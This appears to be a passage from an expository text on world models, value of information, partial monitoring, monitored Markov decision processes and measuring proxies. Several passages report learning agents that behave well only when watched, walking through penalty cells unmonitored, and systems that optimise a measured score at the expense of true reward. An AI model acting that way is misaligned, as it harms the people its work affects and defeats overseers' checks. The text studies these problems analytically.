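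The theorem in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" covers only the simplest optimal regulators, despite the "every" in the title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well, but call them unnecessarily complex.

Critics object more strongly to the word "model". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that the proof gives the regulator a perfect view of the state, and that a regulator which just copies the state to its output would count as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that if one response works in every state, a regulator that ignores the system and always gives that response also counts as a model of it. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) concludes that a definition this permissive provides no evidence that agents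 need internal models. This criticism seems right, because a regulator can satisfy the theorem without containing any information about how the system works.

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator imperfect data and has it maximise expected reward instead of minimising entropy. Two sets of data that lead to the same belief state present the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. Wentworth was unsure whether this would hold for a regulator that minimises entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.

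Such a regulator behaves as if it had calculated a belief state, but it may not have done so. Wentworth therefore adds conditions that force it to store one. Some data arrive early, and the regulator must summarise them before later data determine which decision it faces. The summary must be as small as possible without making any decision worse. Any two different beliefs must also require different choices in at least one possible later decision. Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to the belief state.

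How much the cleaning robot needs to remember depends on the variety of decisions it might face. If the penalty is always 2 for sweeping and 10 for leaving dirt, the robot should leave the room alone whenever the probability that it is clean exceeds 0.8. It needs to remember only whether the probability exceeds 0.8, which takes one bit. But suppose the penalty for sweeping could be anything from 0 to 10, and the robot learns it only after the camera has been switched off. For any two different probabilities, there is now some sweeping penalty at which the robot should sweep in one case but not the other, so it has to remember the probability itself.

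Control engineers have a related result, the *internal model principle*. Imagine a stabiliser that cancels the effect of a regular swell on a ship. Once the deck is level, its sensor reads zero, but the swell continues. The stabiliser must therefore generate the opposing rhythm from its own internal state. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what the general argument assumes:

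- The controller eventually brings the system into its target states and keeps it there.
- From then on, the controller's own state evolves without depending on its sensor input.
- Each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

A "model" here is a simplified copy that groups the original's states and changes in step with it. The first two assumptions make the controller a model of the whole system, including itself, and the third makes it a model of the environment. Baltieri and colleagues consider the second assumption strong, because a controller that faces noise has to keep reacting to its sensor. They find the third hard to justify in practice. They also prove that a controller with such an internal model can be interpreted as updating beliefs about which states are possible, although in this interpretation its inputs never affect the beliefs.

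Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop these assumptions and let the agent see only part of its environment. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. After an action and a reading, the new belief always includes every environment state that is possible given the old belief, the action and the reading. So an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model, at least in the deterministic, step-by-step systems that the proof covers.

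That model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, while a detective's beliefs change with each clue. The theorem applies to both, so Virgo and colleagues reject the advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues use a more demanding test for a world model. They ask whether someone could recover T(s′ | s, a), the probabilities of moving between states, from the agent's choices alone. Their theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with unchanging rules and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input.

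A goal is a sequence of one or more conditions on states and actions, or a choice between such sequences. Each condition applies now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's *depth* is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

To recover the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, an investigator offers the agent a choice between two bets on repeated trials of a in s. Under one bet, s′ must follow at most r times. Under the other, it must follow more than r times. The agent's first action reveals which bet it has chosen. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and there are ten trials. "At most 2" succeeds with probability 0.38 and "at most 3" with probability 0.65, so an optimal agent switches bets when r reaches 3. The switch puts the probability at around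 0.3. For a probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. The relative error can still be large for rare transitions, so an imperfect agent may know little about them. An agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices give no information about them.

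They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell with depth at roughly the predicted rate. This is encouraging for small environments but is weak evidence about large ones. The theorem also doesn't prove that an agent plans with its world model, only that its policy contains the information.

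*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see the full state. Here δ must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by coin toss would have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents with deterministic policies in fully observed environments. Each goal offers a choice between only two sequences, such as reaching s′ on one trial or missing it on several trials in a row. If an optimal agent prefers three misses to one hit, but one hit to four misses, then P, the probability of a hit, is less than (1 − P)³ and greater than (1 − P)⁴, which puts it between 0.276 and 0.318.

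The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, the agent can pursue either bet by moving at random, because it will eventually reach s and try a there, and the goals have no time limit. Only the first choice requires the agent to know how likely s′ is. Cifuentes notes that the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell, and that penalising delay could make the result false.

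This works only because the goals refer to real states. If the goals referred to observations instead, and every state produced the same observation, the transition probabilities would not affect whether the agent succeeds. An optimal agent would then not need to know them, and nobody could recover them from its choices. Cifuentes leaves open how much can be recovered when observations reveal part of the state.

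The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent could acquire this knowledge. If every state looks the same, the agent can't tell a world where action a usually leads to s′ from one where it rarely does. An agent that learned only from its own observations would choose the same bet in both worlds and do badly in one. To satisfy the theorem, it would need information from elsewhere, such as its designers or a feedback channel that responds to the real state.

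Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of all of it. The theorems are therefore easier to apply to a simplified description, such as a map of the rooms in a building, than to the world in full detail.

### When one sensor beats another for every purpose

Two sensors may supply the same amount of information about different things, so counting bits is not enough to choose between them. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one sensor is at least as good as another for every purpose.

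Sensor B is a *garbling* of sensor A if someone could produce B's readings from A's, by merging or randomly altering them, without looking at the state again. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities M(o′ | o) such that, for every state s,

P_B(o′ | s) = Σₒ M(o′ | o) P_A(o | s).

The robot's camera, which misses 40% of dirty rooms, is a garbling of a perfect dirt detector. Anyone with the detector could imitate the camera by randomly changing 40% of the "dirty" readings to "clean".

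Blackwell's theorem states that B is a garbling of A exactly when A allows at least as high an expected reward as B for all starting probabilities, available actions and rewards. If B is a garbling of A, anyone with A can imitate B and act as they would have with B, so A is never worse. The converse is harder to prove: if B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better for some decision problem. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows how each sensor behaves and that both sensors cost the same.

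Many pairs of sensors can't be ranked in this way. Suppose a tank is low, normal or high with equal probability. One float switch shows only whether the tank is low, and another shows only whether it is high. The low switch gives the same reading for normal and high, so nobody could use it to imitate the high switch, which distinguishes them. The reverse is also impossible. Each switch supplies 0.92 bits about the level, but the probability of answering a question correctly depends on the question:

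| Question | No switch | Low switch | High switch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tank low? | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Is the tank high? | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it low, normal or high? | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The high switch doesn't help with the first question. When it rules out a high level, low and normal are equally likely, so "not low" is still as good an answer as "low". A sensor that supplies more bits can even be less useful. If the probabilities of low, normal and high are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the high switch supplies 1 bit and the low switch only 0.72. But "not low" is right 80% of the time with or without the high switch, while with the low switch the answer is always right.

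### What a sensor is worth

For a particular decision, the *value of information* is the expected reward of the best policy with the sensor minus that of the best policy without it:

V = Σₒ P(o) maxₐ E[R(s, a) | o] − maxₐ E[R(s, a)].

If the decision-maker's model is correct and the reading is free, V is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the reading. V is zero if no reading would change the best action.

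A single picture has no value for the cleaning robot's decision. It supplies about 0.4 bits, but the robot should sweep even after a "clean" report, as it would without a camera. Two pictures together are worth 0.36 if the camera's errors are independent, because two "clean" reports justify leaving the room alone. If the errors come from a blind spot, taking more pictures doesn't help. A perfect dirt detector would be worth 1, the most any sensor could be worth for this decision.

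A sensor's value depends on which actions the robot can take and the penalty for each. If the penalty for sweeping is 4 instead of 2, a single "clean" report is enough to justify leaving, and one picture is worth 0.8. If the robot can't sweep, even the perfect detector is worth nothing.

Changing the available actions can also reverse the ranking of two sensors, even when the target quantity stays the same. Suppose a tank is equally likely to be low, in the middle or high. Leaving it low or high causes a loss of 10, and each use of the filling or draining control causes a loss of 1. If the operator can only add water, a switch that detects a low level is worth 2/3 and one that detects a high level is worth 1/3, because the first prevents unnecessary filling at two levels and the second at only one. If the operator can only drain the tank, the two values swap.

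A sensor can do harm when the model of its errors is wrong. If the robot mistakes a blind spot for independent errors, it leaves the room after two "clean" pictures. Its expected loss is then 2.6, compared with 2 if it had no camera and always swept.

The robot whose score comes from the camera can do the same damage even with a correct model. If it couldn't see the pictures, it would score best by always sweeping. Seeing them lets it sweep only when the camera shows dirt, which raises its expected score by 1.4 but also raises the expected loss of true reward from 2 to 2.6.

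## Learning when the outcome that matters is often unseen

In the last section, the decision-maker already knew the probabilities and rewards that determine a sensor's value. A learning system must learn these from experience, which often leaves out the outcome that matters. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Sometimes the system can reveal the missing outcome by acting differently and accepting some loss. In other cases no action would reveal it, which limits how well any learner can do.

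### The indistinguishability argument

The cleaning robot's choice between a clean room and one with hidden dirt was one case of a general argument, which has three premises:

1. Two worlds produce the same observations and feedback, with the same probabilities, whatever policy the system follows.
2. The best action differs between the two worlds.
3. The system's behaviour depends only on its observations, its feedback and its own random choices.

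Premises 1 and 3 imply that the system behaves the same way, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. Premise 2 implies that this behaviour cannot be the best in both, so every learner has some regret in at least one.

To see how much, suppose there are two actions, and choosing the wrong one costs d₁ in world 1 and d₂ in world 2. A system that picks the right action for world 1 with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)d₁ in world 1 and pd₂ in world 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, and both are then

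d₁d₂ ÷ (d₁ + d₂).

With costs of 2 and 8, as in the cleaning example, this gives a regret of 1.6. It recurs each time the choice comes up, so the total regret grows in proportion to the number of choices.

Prior knowledge weakens the argument without refuting it. Suppose the designers know that a room which looks clean has dirt hidden in the camera's blind spot only 5% of the time. The robot should then leave such rooms alone. Its regret is still 8 whenever there is hidden dirt, but its average regret is only 0.4. The camera's pictures fit any figure equally well, so the designers must get the 5% from another source, and the pictures would never correct it if it were wrong.

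### A lender who sees only the loans it grants

If some action produces different signals in the two worlds, premise 1 fails and the system can learn. Suppose a lender faces a new group of borrowers, who repay with probability 0.9 if the group is good and 0.3 if it is bad. A repaid loan gains 1 and a default loses 4. The average loan gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 with a good group and loses 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5 with a bad one. Lending is worthwhile if the probability that the group is good exceeds 5/6.

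Suppose a lender starts out 50% sure that a group of applicants is good, and judges each loan only by its own expected gain. It will refuse the first applicant because that loan would lose 1 on average. Refusing produces no data, so the lender's belief stays at 50% and it refuses everyone else too. If the group is good, the lender never finds out and gives up 0.5 on every applicant.

Starting with more confidence only partly protects the lender from this. A lender who is 90% sure that the group is good will grant the first loan. Even in a good group, that loan defaults one time in ten, and a default cuts the lender's confidence to 56%, so the lender stops lending and never learns that it was unlucky. Too low an opinion of the borrowers can therefore last forever, whereas too high an opinion leads to more loans, and the data from those loans corrects it.

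The remedy is to make some loans to learn whether the group repays. Suppose the lender expects 1,000 applicants, lends to the first ten, and continues only if at least seven repay. This rule makes the wrong choice about 1% of the time, whether the group is good or bad. Its expected regret is about 6 with a good group and 51 with a bad one. The 51 includes 25 from the trial loans and 26 from the chance of wrongly continuing. Refusing everyone has a regret of 500 with a good group, and lending to everyone has a regret of 2,500 with a bad one. The best policy that ignores repayments lends to one in six applicants at random and has a regret of 417 with either group.

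At even odds, the ten trial loans lose 10 on average, and the lender needs about 43 later applicants to recover this loss. A lender with only 20 applicants would do better to refuse them all.

Trial loans don't help when lending doesn't reveal the outcome that matters. Suppose the lender knows that the group is good, but each loan may cause 1 unit of hardship that appears in no record. If loans do cause this hardship, the average loan has a true reward of −0.5 instead of 0.5. The repayment records look the same in both cases, so by the formula above no lender can guarantee a regret below 0.25 per applicant, however many loans it makes. To improve on this guarantee, someone would have to add a new feedback channel, such as a survey of borrowers.

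### Partial monitoring and four rates of regret

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) presents a general theory of how fast a learner's regret must grow when feedback is incomplete. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. The paper describes a game of T rounds. In each round, the learner chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome. A loss matrix L gives the learner's loss for each combination of action and outcome, and a feedback matrix H gives the signal the learner receives. The learner knows both matrices but sees only the signal, not the outcome or the loss.

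The lender's game has these entries:

| Action | Loss if the borrower would repay | Loss if the borrower would default | Signal if the borrower would repay | Signal if the borrower would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| Lend | −1 | 4 | "repaid" | "defaulted" |

Learning when the outcome that matters is often unseen is a version of *apple tasting*, a standard example that *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2024) analyses. Tasting an apple reveals whether it is rotten but makes it unsellable.

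To choose between two actions, the learner needs only the difference between their average losses. Each signal that an action can produce has a row of numbers, with a 1 for every outcome that leads to that signal and a 0 for the others. The learner can estimate the difference in average loss if and only if the row of loss differences is a weighted sum of these signal rows. This is essentially the test for functional observability, with the loss difference as the target quantity. For the lender, the loss differences are (−1, 4) and the signal rows for lending are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the repayment records are enough.

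A game is *globally observable* if the signals from all the actions together are enough to compare every pair of actions. It is *locally observable* if the learner can compare any two *neighbours* using only the signals from those two, along with those from any action that is also best wherever the two tie. Neighbours are actions between which the best choice switches when the frequencies of the outcomes change slightly. Bartók and colleagues prove that these properties divide games into four classes:

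| Class | Condition | Lowest possible worst-case regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | Lending when a guarantor covers every default |
| Easy | Locally observable | about √T | Lending when the lender sees repayments |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | about T^(2/3) | Setting prices when buyers only accept or refuse |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | proportional to T | Lending that may cause unrecorded hardship |

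A rough calculation explains the two middle rates. If two actions differ in average loss by g, a learner needs about 1/g² informative signals to tell which is better. In an easy game, the learner gets these signals by playing the two actions, so each signal adds at most g to its regret, and finding the better action adds about 1/g in total. A learner that never finds the better action has regret of up to gT. The worst case is the value of g that makes these two amounts equal, 1/√T, which gives a regret of about √T.

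In a hard game, the learner has to get its signals from some other action, and each use of that action adds a fixed amount of regret, however small g is. Finding the answer then adds about 1/g² of regret, which equals gT when the regret is about T^(2/3). *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the difference between easy and hard games as a small or a heavy price for information. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 1,000 in an easy game and 10,000 in a hard one.

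The lender's √T regret is a worst case, when the repayment rate is so close to the 80% break-even rate that the lender needs many loans to tell whether it is above or below. For any fixed repayment rate other than 80%, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

Pricing is hard because the seller never sees the most each buyer would pay, only whether the buyer accepts the price offered. Suppose the seller wants to compare a price of 1 with a price of 3. Buyers whose maximum is 1 or 2 all accept 1 and refuse 3, but the seller loses more by charging 1 to those who would have paid 2. The seller can tell the two groups apart only by offering 2, which may be a bad price.

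A game can be hopeless even if most outcomes are visible. In an example by Bartók and colleagues, action A loses 1 unit on outcome 1, rising to 6 on outcome 6, while action B loses 6 units on outcome 1, falling to 1 on outcome 6. The learner can identify the first four outcomes but gets the same signal for 5 and 6. Suppose outcome 1 occurs in 45% of rounds and the shared signal appears in the rest. If that signal always means outcome 5, action A is better by an average of 0.6 per round. If it always means outcome 6, action B is better by 0.5. Because the two cases produce the same signals, no learner can guarantee an average regret below 0.27 per round.

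The classification took several papers to complete. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) established the four classes for games with two outcomes. Bartók and colleagues extended them to any finite number of outcomes, except for games where an adversary chooses the outcomes and some actions are duplicate or otherwise degenerate. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) classified those games. No learner can meet the usual standard of comparison in hopeless games, so some researchers use a different one, as *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes.

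### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

In partial monitoring, an action affects only the current round. A household robot's actions also affect where it will be next, and whether anyone will be there to judge it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to this setting. The environment always produces a true reward, but a *monitor* determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor might be a homeowner who is sometimes out, or a sensor that covers only some rooms. The monitor has its own states, which the agent's actions can change, and its own rewards, such as a penalty for being monitored. The agent sees the states of both the environment and the monitor. Its task is to maximise the total reward from both, including any reward it does not see.

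Parisi and colleagues keep the monitor separate from the environment so an agent can learn that spilt water is just as bad when the owner is out. Their guarantee also assumes that the monitor is *truthful*, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. Channels that report false rewards need different remedies.

Treating missing rewards as zero can mislead an agent about which actions are best. Suppose an agent moves between places A, B and C, and can ask to see the reward for each move without penalty. A round trip between A and B earns −10 on one leg and 2 on the other, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C is better, because it earns −1 and 1, for a total of 0. But if the agent counts missing rewards as zero, it can ask to see only the 2, and will conclude that the trip between A and B is worth 2.

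Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling missing rewards on a grid of nine cells. The goal was worth 1, some cells carried a penalty of 10, and monitoring cost 0.2 per step. All five methods were variants of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each state. In two versions of the task, one of them without penalties, the agent could simply ask to be monitored. In another, it had to switch monitoring on or off by pushing a button in one of the cells. The researchers ran each method 100 times, and each always settled on the same policy within 10,000 steps:

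- Agents that counted missing rewards as zero walked straight through the penalty cells unmonitored, and asked for monitoring only to collect the reward at the goal.
- Agents that ignored steps with missing rewards paid for monitoring all the time. In the button version, they moved at random whenever monitoring was off.
- Two methods kept separate value estimates for the environment and the monitor. Both solved the tasks without a button, but with the button one got stuck against a wall and the other never switched monitoring off.
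- Agents that learned a table of average rewards from monitored steps, and used it to fill in the missing ones, found the best policy in every version.

The successful method provably works in any finite problem of this kind if the monitor is truthful, every state remains reachable, and the agent can see each reward under at least some conditions. Learning still took longer than for an agent that always saw its rewards, up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy.

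### Paying to see a reward

The guarantee also assumes that the agent keeps exploring. Many learning methods encourage exploration through optimism, where the agent assumes that any untried action is excellent, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is disappointing. This works for the lender, who gets information by lending, but it fails if the informative action is already known to be bad.

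*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are excellent, so it takes the nearer one and avoids the penalty. Because it doesn't see the reward, it never corrects its estimate and takes the small coin every time. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can learn this only by pushing the button at least once.

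Their solution is to separate exploration from the estimates of value. Sometimes the agent picks the combination of state and action it has tried least and goes there by the quickest route it knows, whatever reward it expects. These trips become rarer as experience accumulates. The researchers compared this method with five others in several small worlds under five kinds of monitor, with 100 runs each. One monitor hid non-zero rewards at random half the time. The others required the agent to give up some reward, press a button, ask an expert who happened to be available, or make a correct sequence of requests that also reduced its reward. Only the new method found the best policy in the great majority of runs in every setting. Even with the random monitor, which the agent could not influence, optimistic agents settled on inferior policies.

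### Assuming the worst about rewards that nobody sees

Exploration can't help if some rewards are never visible. The problem is then *unsolvable*, meaning that no policy is the best in every world that fits what the agent could observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a pessimistic algorithm for this case. It assigns the lowest possible value to every reward it has not observed and looks for the best policy under that assumption.

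In one example, an agent can go right, up or left. A snake is on the right, gold bars are above, and on the left is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent never sees the result of going left. A pessimistic agent tries going left several times, sees nothing, assumes a snake is there, and settles for the gold.

An agent that was pessimistic from the start would make the same mistake as the lender who refuses everyone, because it would avoid rewards it could have seen by trying. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore set aside some episodes to try to observe unseen rewards. An agent can never be certain it has tried enough. If a reward is visible with probability μ on each attempt, n attempts all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. For a reward that is visible 3% of the time, 100 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. The algorithm therefore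 keeps trying, but the number of episodes it uses for this grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

They prove an upper limit on how many steps the agent spends following a policy noticeably worse than the best pessimistic one. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. Lowering that probability from 100% to 5% multiplies the limit by 20. They also show, in a simpler setting, that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ.

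The main test was a grid with gold worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1, a snake worth −10, and some cells whose reward of −10 was never visible. A button switched on monitoring, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. Over 30 runs, the new algorithm learned to reach the chest while avoiding both the snake and the hidden penalties, even when monitoring revealed rewards only 5% of the time. In the 5% version, giving it a correct model of the monitor reduced the steps it needed by 30% on average. The exploration method of Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling kept visiting the cells with hidden penalties because its estimates of their rewards stayed at their random initial values. Across 48 other benchmarks, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in five.

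The comparison on the main grid makes the new algorithm's advantage look larger than it is. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the older method would eventually learn to avoid the hidden penalties if its initial guesses were pessimistic. The hidden cells were also worth exactly the minimum that the new algorithm assumes. The test shows that pessimism avoids hidden penalties, but it could not show how much reward pessimism gives up when a hidden cell is valuable.

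That loss can be large and permanent. Suppose the choice between left and up has the same rewards as the grid: 1 for treasure, −10 for a snake and 0.1 for gold. If outside evidence makes the agent 99% sure that the treasure is on the left, going left yields 0.89 on average, almost nine times as much as the gold. Going left has the higher average reward whenever the probability of treasure is above about 92%. A pessimistic agent takes the gold anyway, and no later experience will change that choice.

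Pessimism about rewards also differs from minimising worst-case regret. A pessimistic cleaning robot would always sweep, because hidden dirt would carry a larger penalty than sweeping. Its worst-case regret would then be 2, compared with 1.6 for the policy that minimises it. Pessimism also depends on having an alternative whose reward the agent can see. If the agent never sees any of the environment's rewards, every policy looks equally bad apart from the monitor's penalties, so pessimism can't help it choose how to do the task.

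### Guessing from similar cases

People usually assume that an unseen outcome resembles outcomes they have seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested whether a neural network could generalise in this way. They simulated a robot that waters plants in a room where it sees rewards only in the left half. The problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes rules out a world in which it should not water the plants on the right. But the network learned from the left half to predict a reward for watering a dry plant, and the robot earned nearly as much reward in the right half as in the left.

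The researchers then put cacti in the right half only, with a penalty for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered the ordinary plants, although it could see the difference. It had no feedback about cacti, so its network applied to them what it had learned about other plants.

Their remedy is a milder form of pessimism. They trained 500 networks on the monitored half from different random starting points, so that the networks tended to disagree about unfamiliar plants. A method called k-of-N repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the policy against the average of the k that predict the least reward. The left half included cacti, and the right half also had new kinds of plant. With a single network, the robot watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode on average, though this varied widely between runs. With the worst five networks out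 of ten, it watered that kind 80% less and watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half 17% more often. Using only the worst one in ten gave almost the same results.

This is a better compromise than assuming the worst about everything unseen, because the robot can still act in the right half of the room. But the experiment measures caution rather than correctness. Not watering unfamiliar plants works well if they are cacti, but other plants could die. In the 2026 version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling say that success depends largely on how the agent represents its surroundings, how well the network generalises, and how regular the rewards are. The agent cannot tell from its own data whether rewards in the unmonitored half are regular. If ordinary plants on the right needed no water, all 500 networks could give the same wrong answer, and the robot would go on watering them until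 someone installed a sensor there.

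## Optimising a measure that leaves something out

A sensor in the right half of the room would solve the watering robot's problem, but no sensor exists for many of the quantities people care about most, such as health and welfare. Some effects of a decision also take decades to appear. The test for functional observability does not help, because it requires equations linking the readings to the target, and nobody has those for welfare. Designers therefore score systems on something they can measure, and whatever the measure leaves out does not affect the score.

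### Constructs and validity

Social scientists call a quantity of this kind a *construct*. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply social scientists' methods for measuring constructs to computer systems. Researchers first choose observable quantities they think are related to the construct, then choose a *measurement model*, a set of assumptions about how the two are linked. The simplest model of a person's socioeconomic status is that it equals their income. That model would rank an artist with a large inheritance and a small income far too low.

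A measure is *reliable* if similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Reliability roughly corresponds to small random error and validity to small systematic error.

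Validity is harder to test because nobody has the true value for comparison. Jacobs and Wallach look for seven kinds of evidence:

- *Face validity*: the results look plausible.
- *Content validity*: the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else.
- *Convergent validity*: it agrees with other measures of the construct that researchers have already validated.
- *Discriminant validity*: it doesn't follow some other construct more closely than it should.
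- *Predictive validity*: it predicts related facts that did not go into it.
- *Hypothesis validity*: it supports what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct.
- *Consequential validity*: using it has acceptable effects, including effects on society.

None of these is conclusive. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of another program based on arrests, but both would count false arrests as reoffending and miss crimes that led to no arrest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' work.

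### Health cost as a measure of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019) had a rare chance to test a widely used measure against what it was meant to represent. US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find those patients. The software in this study used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

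The researchers obtained the scores, claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

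The two results fit together because cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

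They also trained new predictors on the same data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. When the outcome was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The two predictors were otherwise hard to tell apart, since each predicted the other's outcome reasonably well. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores.

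A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Doctors can only record conditions in patients they see, so the count may still understate illness among people with poor access to care. The study also adopts, without testing it, the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

The measure in the health study was misleading even though nobody was trying to raise the patients' costs. Trying to raise a measure adds a further problem. Economists study it as a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent whose work the principal can't fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers agents who have several tasks. Its first example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers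 would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills the tests covered.

Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into tested skills and t₂ into untested ones. The test score equals t₁ plus a random error with variance σ², and the school pays a fixed wage plus α for each point. Let B(t₁, t₂) be the benefit to the students and C(t₁, t₂) the teacher's personal cost of the effort. Subscripts denote derivatives, so B₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on tested skills. If the teacher puts some effort into both, the best rate of pay is

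α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)],

where r is the teacher's aversion to risk. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much untested teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of tested teaching. The top line is therefore the net benefit of an extra unit of tested teaching, and the bottom line reduces the rate when test scores are noisy.

If an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 1, and each extra tested hour displaces half an hour of untested teaching, the top line is 0.5. Even with a perfectly accurate test, the school should pay only half of what tested teaching is worth. If untested teaching is worth 2 an hour, the best rate is zero. But if work on tested skills makes untested teaching easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate exceeds B₁ when the test is accurate.

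Holmstrom and Milgrom have a starker result for work whose unmeasured part is essential. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not how much attention the builder gives to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder can shift effort freely between speed and detail. Any bonus for speed then draws all the builder's effort to speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed wage. This holds even if the homeowner can measure speed exactly and the builder doesn't mind risk.

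The result depends on the builder being willing to do some work for a fixed wage and to divide it as the homeowner asks. This condition fails for a system that learns only from its score, because a constant score gives training nothing to improve. The builder is more like a system that already behaves reasonably before the scoring starts, which designers can then train lightly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs, so that one worker has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. That remedy seems easier to apply to AI, at least where the tasks can be separated.

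### An example with square roots

Suppose the true reward is √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* share a budget of 100 units, but the score measures only *a*. The system starts with 20 units in each and increases *a* in steps, using the 60 idle units before it takes any from *b*.

| Stage | a (measured) | b (unmeasured) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| Half the idle resources used | 50 | 20 | 11.5 |
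| All the idle resources used | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Half of b taken | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| All of b taken | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
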